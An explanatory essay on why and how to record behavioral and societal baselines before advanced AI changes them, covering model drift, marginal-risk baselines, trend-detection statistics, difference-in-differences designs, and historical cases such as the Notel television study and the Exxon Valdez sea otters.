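# Establishing behavioral and societal baselines before advanced AI changes them

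## What a baseline is and what it is for

A baseline is a documented measurement of a state, made so that later measurements can be compared with it. Doctors take one before a course of treatment, ecologists take one before a dam is built, and climate scientists use the carbon dioxide record that began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. Baselines are needed for AI systems because the systems change, sometimes without notice. They are also needed for what people read, how they work and what they can do unaided, because these may change too.

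A school board may ask in 2030 whether its sixteen-year-olds write worse without AI help than sixteen-year-olds did in 2026. It can test the pupils of 2030, but the 2026 group will be twenty by then and can no longer be tested as sixteen-year-olds. To make the comparison, the board needs essays that somebody set under known conditions and marked in 2026, along with the written marking scheme. Without these, it will have little evidence for choosing between competing opinions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) faced the same difficulty with news and online content when it brought together sixteen investigators and researchers to work out how to measure the effects of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). The choice of baseline emerged as one of four questions that any serious attempt has to settle.

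### Drift, instrument drift and indicators

Drift is a change in the thing measured that accumulates over time, whether or not anyone intended it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which proposes testing AI systems with methods from psychology, gives examples for language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model may invent fewer facts while refusing more requests, or grow warmer and also more inclined to flatter, while keeping the same public name. A researcher who tests a model by that name in March and again in September may be testing two different systems.

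Instrument drift is a change in the measuring tool that looks like a change in the thing measured. If examiners mark more strictly in 2030 than in 2026, scores will fall even where the writing is just as good. Whether a change is real drift or instrument drift depends on what the investigator set out to measure, so a usable baseline must state what it measures. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), on the design of humanoid robots, notes that a robot may start to behave differently because a sensor has lost its calibration or a part has worn, with no change in the AI model inside it. That is real drift to an investigator who studies the robot, but instrument drift to one who studies only the model and so counts the sensor as part of the measuring tool.

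An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because it stands for something wider, as the hiring of young workers may stand for the health of entry-level work. An indicator can change even when the thing it stands for does not. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT, but acknowledges in its own research that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause duplicate counts, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. If people bought more devices, the count could rise while the number of people using ChatGPT stayed the same.

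Surveys avoid that problem, but combining figures from different surveys can mislead. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 said they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported that June that the Pew Research Center had put chatbot use at 49% of US adults, up from 33% two years earlier. Each survey shows a clear rise, but an analyst who took the 52% from the first as the "before" and the 49% from the second as the "after" would wrongly conclude that AI use in the United States had fallen.

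### What a baseline is not

People confuse "baseline" with several related terms, and the confusion does practical harm. A benchmark is a test of ability. Mirza and González-Bailón's *Artificial Intelligence and the Measurement Imperative* describes benchmarks as data and metrics that together define a task and give a shared reference point for comparing models. A benchmark score can form part of a baseline if someone keeps the test and the conditions it was run under. But once every model scores 98% on a test, developers move on to a harder one because the old test no longer ranks the models, even though it would still show any later decline.

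A target is a level someone wants to reach, and a threshold is often a level they fear reaching. Either can be set without measuring anything, but many thresholds depend on a baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the threshold should usually refer to the increase AI causes. It also recommends that developers state this increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. When a threshold is defined as an increase over a baseline, changing the baseline also changes the limit.

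A forecast describes a future state. The terms are easy to confuse because budget offices often call a projection under current policy a "baseline". A comparison group differs from a baseline because it consists of people, places or systems that the suspected cause has not reached. Investigators use it to estimate what would have happened without that cause. In the school example, the comparison group would be pupils in 2030 who had grown up without AI, though the board might not find any.

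These categories are easy to confuse because the same figure can be a baseline, a target or neither. Suppose a developer releases a model and reports that it refuses 4% of requests. The 4% is a baseline if the developer has kept the 1,000 test requests, the model's answers, the date, the settings and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal, because anyone with access to those records can repeat the measurement. (The record of how, when and with what settings a measurement was made is its metadata.) If the developer decides that the next version must refuse no more than 4%, the figure is a target, whether or not anyone has tested a model. If the figure survives only in a launch announcement, it is neither, because the measurement can't be repeated and the developer hasn't committed to meeting the figure.

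The same 4% can be both a baseline and a target, which makes it less reliable as a measure. Mirza and González-Bailón recall an old finding of social science that a measure used to make decisions soon stops being a good measure, because people then have an incentive to influence it. A developer who wanted to hold refusals at 4% could tune the model on those 1,000 requests and others like them. The measured rate would then stay at 4% even if refusals rose on all other requests.

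A baseline also doesn't show whether a change is for the better. A rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 9% might mean that the model now declines dangerous requests it used to answer, or that it has begun to refuse harmless questions about medicines. An investigator can find out which only by reading the stored answers.

### A single reading and a running series

A baseline can be a single reading taken before an event or a series of the same measurement repeated at intervals. A series also shows how much the quantity normally varies and where it was already heading. To see why this matters, suppose two firms record the share of their new hires who are under 25, and both bring in an AI tool at the start of 2023.

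| Year | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40% | 25% |
| 2019 | 38% | 28% |
| 2020 | 37% | 29% |
| 2021 | 34% | 30% |
| 2022 | 33% | 33% |
| 2023 | 31% | 33% |
| 2024 | 29% | 34% |
| 2025 | 27% | 33% |

An analyst who compares only 2022 with 2025 sees a fall of six points at Firm A and no change at Firm B, and will probably conclude that the tool caused the fall at Firm A and had no effect at Firm B. Data from the earlier years reverse both conclusions. Firm A's share was already falling by about 1.8 points a year, and a straight line fitted to 2018–2022 reaches 27.4% in 2025, within half a point of the actual figure. Firm B's share had been rising at the same pace, and its line reaches 38% in 2025, five points above the actual 33%. No year before the tool was more than 0.8 points from that line, so something happened at Firm B that the comparison with 2022 alone does not show.

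A straight line is only one guess about what would have happened without the tool, and it is based on only five years of data. Even so, the analyst who has the data series knows which firm to investigate.

Researchers can establish part of an AI system's baseline quickly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps with software tools, through the same scenario repeatedly. The spread of the results sets a normal range, and behavior outside that range counts as drift. Researchers can't rerun a year to see how much hiring or public trust would have varied by chance, so a society's normal range has to come from measurements taken over years. A few such series are under way. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* tracks how Americans use AI at home and at work. The Global Pulse, described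 in Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, asks people in many countries every two months how much they trust AI and whether they know anyone who has lost a job to automation. Both began after chatbots had spread, so they can show changes from now on but not the trend that chatbots interrupted.

### Models can be stored and societies cannot

An AI model's behavior comes largely from its weights, the numbers set during training. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change, either because the provider offers a dated version that it labels as fixed (a snapshot) or because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A researcher in 2030 who has a copy of a 2026 model's weights and the software to run them can ask the model a question that nobody thought of in 2026. Researchers can therefore measure such a model's baseline later, as long as somebody keeps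 a copy, but if a model exists only as an online service, they can do so only until the provider changes or withdraws it.

Researchers have to measure a society at the time. They can sometimes reconstruct a lost baseline from archives, but archives preserve only what people happened to write down, and no one can go back and give the adults of 2026 a test they never took. The same limit applies to how people use AI. Researchers can still run a stored chatbot in 2030, but its users will have had four more years of experience with such systems and will ask for different things.

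### What "before" can mean in late 2026

"Before AI" has no single cutoff date, but the usual candidate is late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Researchers can study the years before then only through existing records. Those years were not free of AI either, because machine learning already ran social media feeds, a fact that Jackson notes few users recognize. Writers on AI risk often set the cutoff later. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives "2023-level technology" as an example of a pre-AI baseline, although the public already had chatbots by then.

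"Before" can also mean before the release of a particular model. This sense matters most inside AI companies, which increasingly assess marginal risk, the amount of risk a new model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model as possible baselines. At least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred in some form to competitors' models. There is a case for comparing against those models, because a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the release would change in the world as it is.

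A baseline of this kind moves with every release. Suppose companies accept any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk from models already available, and each new model adds 4%. After ten releases, the risk is 48% higher than at the start, yet no company has broken the rule. The second release would have failed against a fixed baseline. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers share no common baseline, whereas most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems against a stable one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes today's AI at all and, if so, whether it includes the company's own systems. A company that reports marginal risk could remove much of the confusion by dating its baseline and keeping an older one alongside it.

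A third sense is local and means before AI agents reached a given trade. That date differs between programmers and plumbers, and some occupations have not reached it yet. It also varies by activity. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 51% of US respondents say they never use AI to write, down from 60% the previous August. Researchers can still find and test people who write without AI, but there are fewer of them each year, and they may differ from other people in ways unrelated to AI.

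Last, "before" can mean before systems that do not yet exist. Anyone can still collect this kind of baseline by measuring now, but it will record a society already partway through a change. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. When use changes that fast, the date on a baseline needs to include the month as well as the year.

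### The argument for recording early

The case for taking baselines now, before anyone knows which of them will matter, has four premises:

1. Large changes from AI are possible.
2. Some of them will be gradual, or people will dispute their size or cause.
3. Nobody will be able to observe the earlier state later.
4. Recording is cheap compared with the cost of being wrong.

The first premise requires only that such change be possible. On the second, Jackson notes that the change might be obvious, such as a sudden surge in productivity, or it might be a series of barely noticeable shifts that are hard to attribute to AI, as happened with globalization and social media. Existing statistics may miss such shifts. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue that official economic figures poorly reflect how AI changes business processes, the quality of services and the organization of work.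 The third premise holds for societies but not for frozen models, so the social records are more urgent.

Only the fourth is open to reasonable dispute. A record is worth its cost *c* when *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that a costly decision will depend on the quantity, *q* is the chance that the record would then prevent a wrong decision, and *L* is the loss from that decision. As an invented example, a survey series might cost $200,000 in total and have a 5% chance of mattering to a decision where a mistake would lose $20 million. If the record had a 50% chance of preventing that mistake, its expected value would be $500,000, and it would be well worth keeping. If the chance were only 10%, the expected value would be $100,000, which is less than the series costs.

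Skeptics can object that governments and companies ignore plenty of good data, and that a record can't settle a question if its keepers let it lapse or failed to write down their methods. They can also object that there is always something else worth measuring, and a hundred cheap series add up to an expensive program. Both are reasons not to record everything, but they are much weaker objections to a short list of measurements tied to decisions that someone already expects to face, like the school board's question about writing.

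## How a change is detected and traced to a cause

Comparing a new measurement with a baseline can show that something has changed without showing why. Climate scientists treat these as two steps, detection and attribution. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines detection as demonstrating that the climate, or a system it affects, has changed "in some defined statistical sense", without giving a reason. A change counts as detected if natural variability alone would be unlikely to produce it, for example with a probability below 10%. Attribution means estimating how much each of several causes contributed to the change and assessing the confidence in that estimate.

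A 10% threshold is too loose for tracking many indicators at once. If a statistics office tracked 100 quantities and none had changed, about ten would still appear to have changed by chance.

Attribution is hard for different reasons in different fields. According to ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, which quotes the panel's sixth assessment, researchers who study the climate itself mainly have to separate human influence from the climate's own variability. Those who study its impacts, on harvests for instance, often have to separate the effect of climate from other human and natural influences. Researchers tracing changes in jobs and schools to AI face the same problem as those studying climate impacts, because interest rates, pandemics and new laws also affect jobs and schools.

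### A change without an agreed cause

A change can be detected without anyone understanding its causes, as the IPCC (2007) pointed out. The employment of young Americans is a current example. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while the employment of experienced workers held steady. They still found the decline when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely, but they call it only "consistent with" an effect of AI.

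The AI company Anthropic found a similar but weaker pattern in US government survey data. Since ChatGPT's release, young workers had started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Its researchers note that the young workers who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

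These findings can all be true. For example, a graduate who fails to find work and enrolls in a master's program lowers employment without raising unemployment. But the findings don't establish the cause, which may remain unsettled for a long time. Anthropic's researchers point out that studies of how industrial robots affect jobs still conflict, and that economists still argue over how many jobs the United States lost to trade with China.

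### How long a series must run

Before anyone can argue about causes, the change has to stand out from the noise. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how long that takes for monthly environmental data such as ozone readings. The answer depends on three quantities:

- *σ*, the noise: how widely the monthly readings scatter around their trend, measured as a standard deviation;
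- *φ*, the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's;
- *ω*, the trend, in units per year.

An investigator estimates the trend by fitting a straight line. The standard error of that estimate, which is the typical size of its error, is about *σ* × √((1 + *φ*)/(1 − *φ*)) divided by *n*^(3/2), where *n* is the number of years. Extra years help in two ways: they add readings, and they give a slope more time to move the line. Weatherhead and colleagues accept a trend as real when the estimate is more than twice its standard error. Because chance sometimes makes the estimate come out low, the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors to have a 90% chance of passing. Solving for *n* gives the number of years needed:

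*n* ≈ [ (3.3 × *σ* / |*ω*|) × √((1 + *φ*)/(1 − *φ*)) ]^(2/3)

Suppose the monthly results of a survey vary around their trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point (*σ* = 1), and a high month tends to follow a high month (*φ* = 0.5). Detecting a trend of 0.05 points a year would then take about 24 years (3.3/0.05 = 66, 66 × √3 ≈ 114, and 114^(2/3) ≈ 24). The same calculation gives about 5 years for a trend of 0.5 points a year. An analyst who overlooked the correlation between months would expect to detect the slower trend in 16 years, which is seven or eight years too soon.

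Slow effects of AI may therefore stay hidden for decades, during which AI will have changed many times. A series that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is now four years long and, with the noise in this example, would reliably reveal only trends of about 0.7 points a year or steeper. Fast effects can be detected sooner, but by then they have caused a larger change. The fast trend moves the survey result by 2.5 points in 5 years, while the slow one moves it by 1.2 points in 24.

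A change can be detected sooner when the data are less noisy. Halving *σ* cuts the 24 years to 15 and the 5 years to about 3, and a survey organization can halve its sampling noise by interviewing four times as many people. Measuring where the effect should be largest also shortens the wait. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that a trend of 5% a decade in ultraviolet radiation would take about as long to detect at Mauna Loa (24 years) as in Detroit (20 years). But they expected a much smaller trend at Mauna Loa, and detecting the trends they expected would take 97 years there and 26 in Detroit. For the same reason, it is better to track exposed occupations than national totals. Anthropic's researchers calculate that if the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, unemployment would rise from 4% to 13% nationally, but from 3% to 43% among the most exposed quarter.

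The formula gives only a planning estimate. It assumes a straight-line trend, which the effects of AI may not follow. To show that AI changed an existing trend, an investigator also needs enough earlier years of data to establish what that trend was. The correlation *φ* is also hard to estimate. For one ozone series the formula gave a wait of 13.6 years, but because *φ* was estimated from only two years of data, the plausible range was 9 to 20 years. If the measuring instrument changes halfway through and the size of the resulting jump in readings is unknown, the wait grows by roughly half. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while removes much of that added delay.

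### Adding a comparison group

A long series of measurements can establish a trend, but tracing it to a cause also requires some idea of what would have happened without that cause. Ecologists who study the effect of a dam or a logging road often use a before-after-control-impact (BACI) design. They measure the affected sites and similar unaffected ones, called controls, before and after the event. Economists call the same approach difference-in-differences.

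Suppose an investigator counts the employees in occupations exposed to AI and in a comparison group of occupations, and scales both counts to start at 100.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Comparison group | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Estimated effect | | | −10 |

The exposed group lost 20, but the comparison group lost 10 without AI, perhaps because of a recession, so the estimated effect of AI is −10 rather than −20. The "before" readings are needed because the groups may start at different levels. Here both started at 100, so comparing the "after" readings alone (80 against 90) also gives −10. If the comparison group had started at 95 and fallen to 85, that comparison would give −5, while the full calculation would still give −10.

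The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can check this directly, because it concerns something that did not happen, but earlier data can make it more or less believable. Suppose the comparison group stood at 100 in each of the three years up to AI's arrival, while the exposed group fell from 106 to 103 to 100. The exposed group was already losing three points a year relative to the comparison group. If the "after" reading comes three years later, that trend accounts for nine of the ten points, and AI for at most about one.

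The assumption also depends on the units. If a comparison group half the size falls from 50 to 45, it has lost 5 employees, or 10%. An investigator who expects equal losses in numbers will put the effect of AI at −15 employees, and one who expects equal percentage losses will put it at −10 employees. Earlier data can show whether the groups used to move together in numbers or in percentages.

Two groups of workers whose unemployment rates move together in ordinary years can still diverge in a crisis. Anthropic's researchers compared unemployment since 2016 among the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI and among workers whose jobs had no measured exposure. The two rates have moved similarly since the pandemic, but during it, unemployment rose far more in the second group, who more often have to work in person. The exposed workers also earn 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them have graduate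 degrees, compared with 4.5% of the others. If universities, banks and consultancies all cut staff for other reasons, the result could easily look like an effect of AI.

### How far weaker designs mislead

In *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses*, Christie, Amano and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much accuracy investigators lose when they skip the baseline or the comparison group. They created artificial animal populations, changed some of them by a known amount, and estimated the change using five study designs. To keep the simulation realistic, they took the size of the changes and the initial differences between sites from 47 real ecological datasets.

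| Design | Right direction | Right direction and within 30% of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with comparison sites (BACI) | 94% | 66% |
| Randomized trial, measured only afterwards | 91% | 51% |
| Before and after, no comparison sites | 76% | 22% |
| Comparison sites, measured only afterwards | 75% | 20% |
| Affected sites only, measured only afterwards | 50% | 9% |

An investigator with only "after" data from the affected sites did no better than a coin toss at telling a rise from a fall. Larger samples did not fix the weak designs. Going from two sites of each kind to fifty raised BACI's score in the last column by about 27 percentage points, but the score for before-and-after studies without comparison sites rose by only 0.2. The extra sites made those studies' estimates more precise but no less biased. Payroll records covering millions of workers have the same weakness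 if nobody can say what would have happened to those workers without AI.

Pescott and Stewart (2020), in *Simulation-based study design accuracy weights are not generalisable*, objected to the odd result that BACI beat randomized trials, which most scientists regard as the best evidence of cause. They attributed it to the simulated trials' lack of baseline measurements, which a real trial would probably include. They are right about the ranking of trials, but their objection gives no reason to rate the designs at the bottom of the table any higher. A bigger limitation is that Christie and colleagues defined the true effect as the change at affected sites minus the change at comparison sites. This definition builds in the parallel-trends assumption, so the simulation could not show how badly BACI performs when that assumption fails.

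Real data still support the ordering. *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, by Christie, Abecasis and colleagues, compared designs within 49 environmental datasets. Before-and-after studies without comparison sites again performed very poorly, and studies with comparison sites but no baseline tended to be more biased than BACI studies, which have both. The paper also found that only 36% of social science studies of interventions used randomization or combined a baseline with a comparison group.

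### A town before and after television

In the summer of 1973, psychologists at the University of British Columbia learned of a Canadian town that had no television reception but was due to get it within a year, which gave them a few months to record a baseline. Tannis MacBeth Williams, who led the project, describes it in *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective*, edited by Steinbring and Granzberg (1980). Her team called the town Notel and compared it with Unitel, a town that received one Canadian channel, and Multitel, which also received three American networks. Census data showed only slight differences between the towns. The team measured all three in 1973, before Notel got its one channel that November, and again two years later. By then about 90% of people in Notel had a television, and median viewing had gone from nothing to 25 hours a week, the same as in the other towns.

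The clearest example comes from community life. The researchers listed every public place and activity in each town, from the ice rink to funerals, and asked residents how often they had taken part in each in the past year. Among the 481 people who answered both times, the average number of participations fell from 65.3 to 50.2 in Notel, from 50.1 to 46.6 in Unitel and from 44.7 to 41.2 in Multitel. The average fell by 15.1 in Notel and by 3.5 in each comparison town, so the estimated effect of television is a drop of 11.6. A researcher who arrived in 1975 without the baseline would have found Notel still the most active of the three towns, and might have concluded that television increases participation in community life.

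Williams's colleagues also watched 120 children in school playgrounds in each period, noting physical and verbal aggression during 21 separate minutes per child. *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (Joy, 1978) reports that aggression rose in Notel but did not change significantly in the other two towns. Joy thought the rise was most likely because television was new to the Notel children and excited them. If so, part of the rise might fade as they got used to television. Joy expected it to last, because children also learn from television that aggression works, but two measurements two years apart can't show whether it did.

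The team tested how well about 480 pupils could read words and phrases that appeared briefly on a screen. Second-grade boys in Notel had read better than boys in the other towns, but by 1975 that lead had gone. Third graders of both sexes, who had been level with or ahead of those in the other towns, had fallen behind. But children who could already read well in 1973 had lost none of their skill when the team retested them, which suggests that television slowed learning to read but did not erode the skill afterwards. Notel's children also lost their lead in thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, and their views of how boys and girls should behave became more traditional.

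The team included a test of spatial ability because they could think of no reason why television would affect it, and the scores showed no effect. If these scores had fallen too, the researchers would have had reason to suspect that something other than television, such as a change in the school, was affecting the results in Notel. Baselines for AI could include measures that AI is not expected to affect, at little extra cost.

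Television was probably the main cause of the changes, but the design leaves room for doubt. With a single "before" reading, the team could not test for parallel trends, meaning whether the towns were already changing in the same way. Only one town gained television, so anything else that happened there in those two years would count as an effect of television. The road between Notel and Unitel improved at about the same time, and a recession set in. Unitel, the comparison town, also changed, because it gained a second channel with better reception. Williams writes that studies without random assignment should make causal claims "cautiously, if at all".

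### When AI reaches everyone

A common objection is that nobody can repeat the Notel study for AI because there is no unexposed group to compare with. Television needed transmitters, which reached some towns years after others, but anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT on the day it was released.

Many people gained access to chatbots at about the same time, but people and organizations start using AI in particular ways at different times. An employer may give an AI tool to one office in March and another in October, and until October the second office can serve as a comparison group. Television also reached different parts of the United States at different times, and *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used those differences to show that television significantly reduced turnout. With many arrival dates, the effect of a single recession or election is much less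 likely to be mistaken for an effect of television. A study in northern Manitoba, described in Steinbring and Granzberg's volume, combined this approach with repeated measurement. It followed one Indigenous community due to get television within a year and another that would get it much later, and tested the same children four times over six years.

Staggered rollout works only if the timing is unrelated to the outcome. Firms that adopt AI early may already be growing faster than others, or cutting costs harder. An employer can remove this problem by choosing at random which office gets the tool first, which takes almost no extra effort if the tool can't reach every office at once. Even a sound estimate may not apply to other versions of the technology. Bühler later found that television lowered turnout only in districts with public television, so the effect depended on what was broadcast.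 The effects of AI tools in 2024 may likewise be a poor guide to the effects of those in 2028.

Where AI's rollout was not staggered, investigators can compare more exposed people with less exposed people. The employment studies do this using scores for how much of each occupation's work AI can perform. The comparison measures only the difference in effects between the groups and misses any effect they share. If AI cut hiring by 10% in highly exposed jobs and by 4% in the rest, the comparison would show a drop of only six percentage points. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that if unemployment rose in parallel for all workers, their method would not attribute the rise to AI.

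Spillovers, in which AI's effect on one group also affects the other, are a more serious problem. Suppose 100 people lose jobs in exposed occupations and 60 of them find new jobs in the comparison occupations. Employment falls by 100 in the exposed group and rises by 60 in the comparison group, so the calculation gives an effect of −160, although only 40 people are out of work. If those 60 instead displace 60 other people, the comparison group's total stays the same and the calculation gives −100. That is the right number of people out of work, but it doesn't show that 60 of them came from the comparison occupations. Comparing whole regions, each with its own labor market, would capture most of these moves, but there are far fewer regions than workers, and their figures are noisier.

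For news and public opinion, even regions may not be separate enough to compare. Someone who has never opened a chatbot still reads articles that others wrote with one and votes in the same elections as people who ask chatbots about the candidates. When spillovers reach everyone, investigators can only compare the present with the past, so their conclusions depend on how early their data series began and how noisy it is.

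## What can be recovered when no baseline was taken

Where nobody measured the past, people have to rely on memory, which is a poor guide to slow change. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and judged later losses against them, so the baseline fell as the stocks shrank. If a stock fell by 30% during each of three successive careers, no scientist would see a loss of more than 30%, although about two-thirds of the fish would be gone.

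Pauly wanted biologists to treat old anecdotes as data. His example was a colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets. Later, in The Solutions Journal, Pauly extended the idea to everyone, since all people first judge change against the world they grew up in. A teacher who qualifies in 2028 may regard essays written with a chatbot's help as ordinary schoolwork. People who judge AI systems may also come to expect more of them each year.

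### Forgetting between generations and within one life

Younger people may never learn what the past was like, which researchers call generational amnesia. People who lived through a change may also forget it and believe things were always as they are now, which is personal amnesia. Interviews with older people can make up for generational amnesia, but personal amnesia makes those interviews unreliable.

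Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested for generational amnesia in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. This gap is probably too large to be explained by old fishers having had more years in which to make a record catch. Few young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although older fishers still remembered it.

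Papworth and colleagues compared English villagers' beliefs about local birds with bird records and found that knowledge was being lost between generations. One of the researchers warned in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) that memories can be "warped by time" and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. The evidence for this loss is still thin, and although Jones, Turvey and colleagues added some in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), they wrote that few others had tested the idea.

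### How ice extends the carbon dioxide record

A proxy is a surviving trace that varies with a quantity nobody measured at the time. The best-known example is the air in polar ice, which extends the carbon dioxide record to long before 1958. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026), air bubbles in ice show that carbon dioxide stayed at 270–280 parts per million from the end of the last ice age until about 1850. The average in 2025 was 425.6 parts per million.

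Scientists trust these figures partly because they understand how the air got there. As snow builds up, the lower layers pack down into a porous material called firn. Air still moves through the firn, but tens of meters down, pressure closes the pores and seals the air into bubbles. The air in the bubbles is therefore younger than the ice around them. Each sample also mixes air from several years, so samples can show a trend over decades but not the seasonal cycle visible at Mauna Loa.

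The other reason is that scientists could check the ice against direct measurements. At Law Dome in Antarctica, snow builds up so fast that some bubbles contain air from as late as 1978. Etheridge and colleagues (1996) used cores from there to build a record that overlaps direct measurements by up to 20 years. They put the typical error at 1.2 parts per million, while the concentration rose by about 20 parts per million during the overlap. They also sampled air at different depths in the firn to find out how the air changed as it moved down.

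Researchers prefer Antarctic ice cores to Greenland cores for measuring past carbon dioxide levels. Greenland's ice contains more impurities, which can react to form carbon dioxide inside the ice, so even a perfectly preserved core can give a wrong measurement.

### The sea otters of Prince William Sound

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 42 million liters of crude oil. Thousands of animals died. Estimates of the number of sea otters killed in the western part of the sound range from 750 to 2,650. *Trends in Sea Otter Population Abundance in Western Prince William Sound* (Bodkin, Ballachey and Esslinger, 2012) attributes most of that gap to the lack of accurate counts before the spill.

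Boat surveys in 1984 and 1985 covered only a 200-meter strip along the shore and did not account for diving otters. They could show whether numbers were rising or falling, but not how many otters there were. Depending on the analysis, the population had either fallen by nearly 3,000 since then or grown slightly, as Bodkin explained in a review of the otter research for See's *Lessons Learned* (2001).

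After the spill, researchers mostly had to compare oiled shores with clean ones, one of the weak designs in the simulations by Christie, Amano and colleagues. Young otters survived less well on the oiled shores, but Bodkin could not rule out that those shores had always been worse for them. For ten years before the spill, however, people had collected dead otters from beaches and determined their ages. Researchers could estimate how survival had changed by comparing those ages with the ages of otters that died after 1989.

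The lack of a baseline also made it hard to say when the otters had recovered. Around northern Knight Island, where the oil was heaviest, researchers added up the otters collected after the spill, dead and alive, to get a minimum pre-spill population of 165. The population was still less than half that in 2000, but had reached 148 by 2011. Ballachey, Monson and colleagues (2014), in *2013 Update on Sea Otter Studies to Assess Recovery*, concluded that the otters had recovered because both their numbers and their ages at death had returned to the estimated pre-spill pattern.

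*Prolonged recovery of sea otters from the Exxon Valdez oil spill* (2013) disputes that the recovery took two decades. The roughly 80 otters in the area after the spill were half the normal population by one baseline, but the paper points out that they exceeded the most recent count from before the spill. It also argues that killer whales, hunting and other disturbances made it impossible to judge recovery in such a small area.

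Data from before an event do not always settle what the event caused, either. Scientists had data on herring in Prince William Sound from before the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but they disagree about whether the spill caused the herring fishery to collapse four years later, in 1993. Ward, Adkison and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating signals of oil spill impacts, climate, and species interactions*, compared five possible causes using data from 1981 onward. They found little support for an effect of oil and more for changes in the flow of fresh water into the sea. But Incardona, Carls and colleagues (2015), in *Very low embryonic crude oil exposures cause lasting cardiac defects*, showed in the laboratory that traces of oil can damage the hearts of developing herring. The date of the collapse is also disputed. Many scientists had ruled out the spill as the cause because of the four-year gap,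 but Thorne and Thomas (2008), in *Herring and the "Exxon Valdez" oil spill*, pointed to data suggesting that the decline began earlier.

Such uncertainty is useful to anyone who might have to pay. Short and Maselko (2023) note in *A Quantitative Comparison of Oil Sources on Shorelines of Prince William Sound* that those responsible for a spill have a clear incentive to point to other sources of pollution. Scientists can answer that argument only if they know how polluted the shore already was. Yet a decade after the Prince William Sound spill, Bodkin wrote that a lack of money had left researchers in most of the affected area little better prepared for another one.

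### Reusing records kept for another purpose

Researchers can sometimes find a baseline in data collected for another purpose. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses such data to study how Facebook affected American students. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges at different times over the next two and a half years. Nobody had set up a study of its effects, but a national survey had been asking students about their health since before Facebook existed. The paper uses more than 430,000 responses from 17 rounds of that survey between 2000 and 2008.

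They also needed the date when Facebook reached each college. They found dates for the first 100 colleges in earlier research and for another 675 in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Facebook's front page used to list the colleges that had just gained access, and the archive saved that page every day and a half on average, so most of the dates should be accurate to within two days. The series ends in the fall of 2005, when Facebook moved the list to a page that the archive saved too rarely to be useful.

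The economists applied difference-in-differences to these arrival dates, comparing colleges that gained access to Facebook with colleges whose access did not change over the same period. Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. The economists estimate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%.

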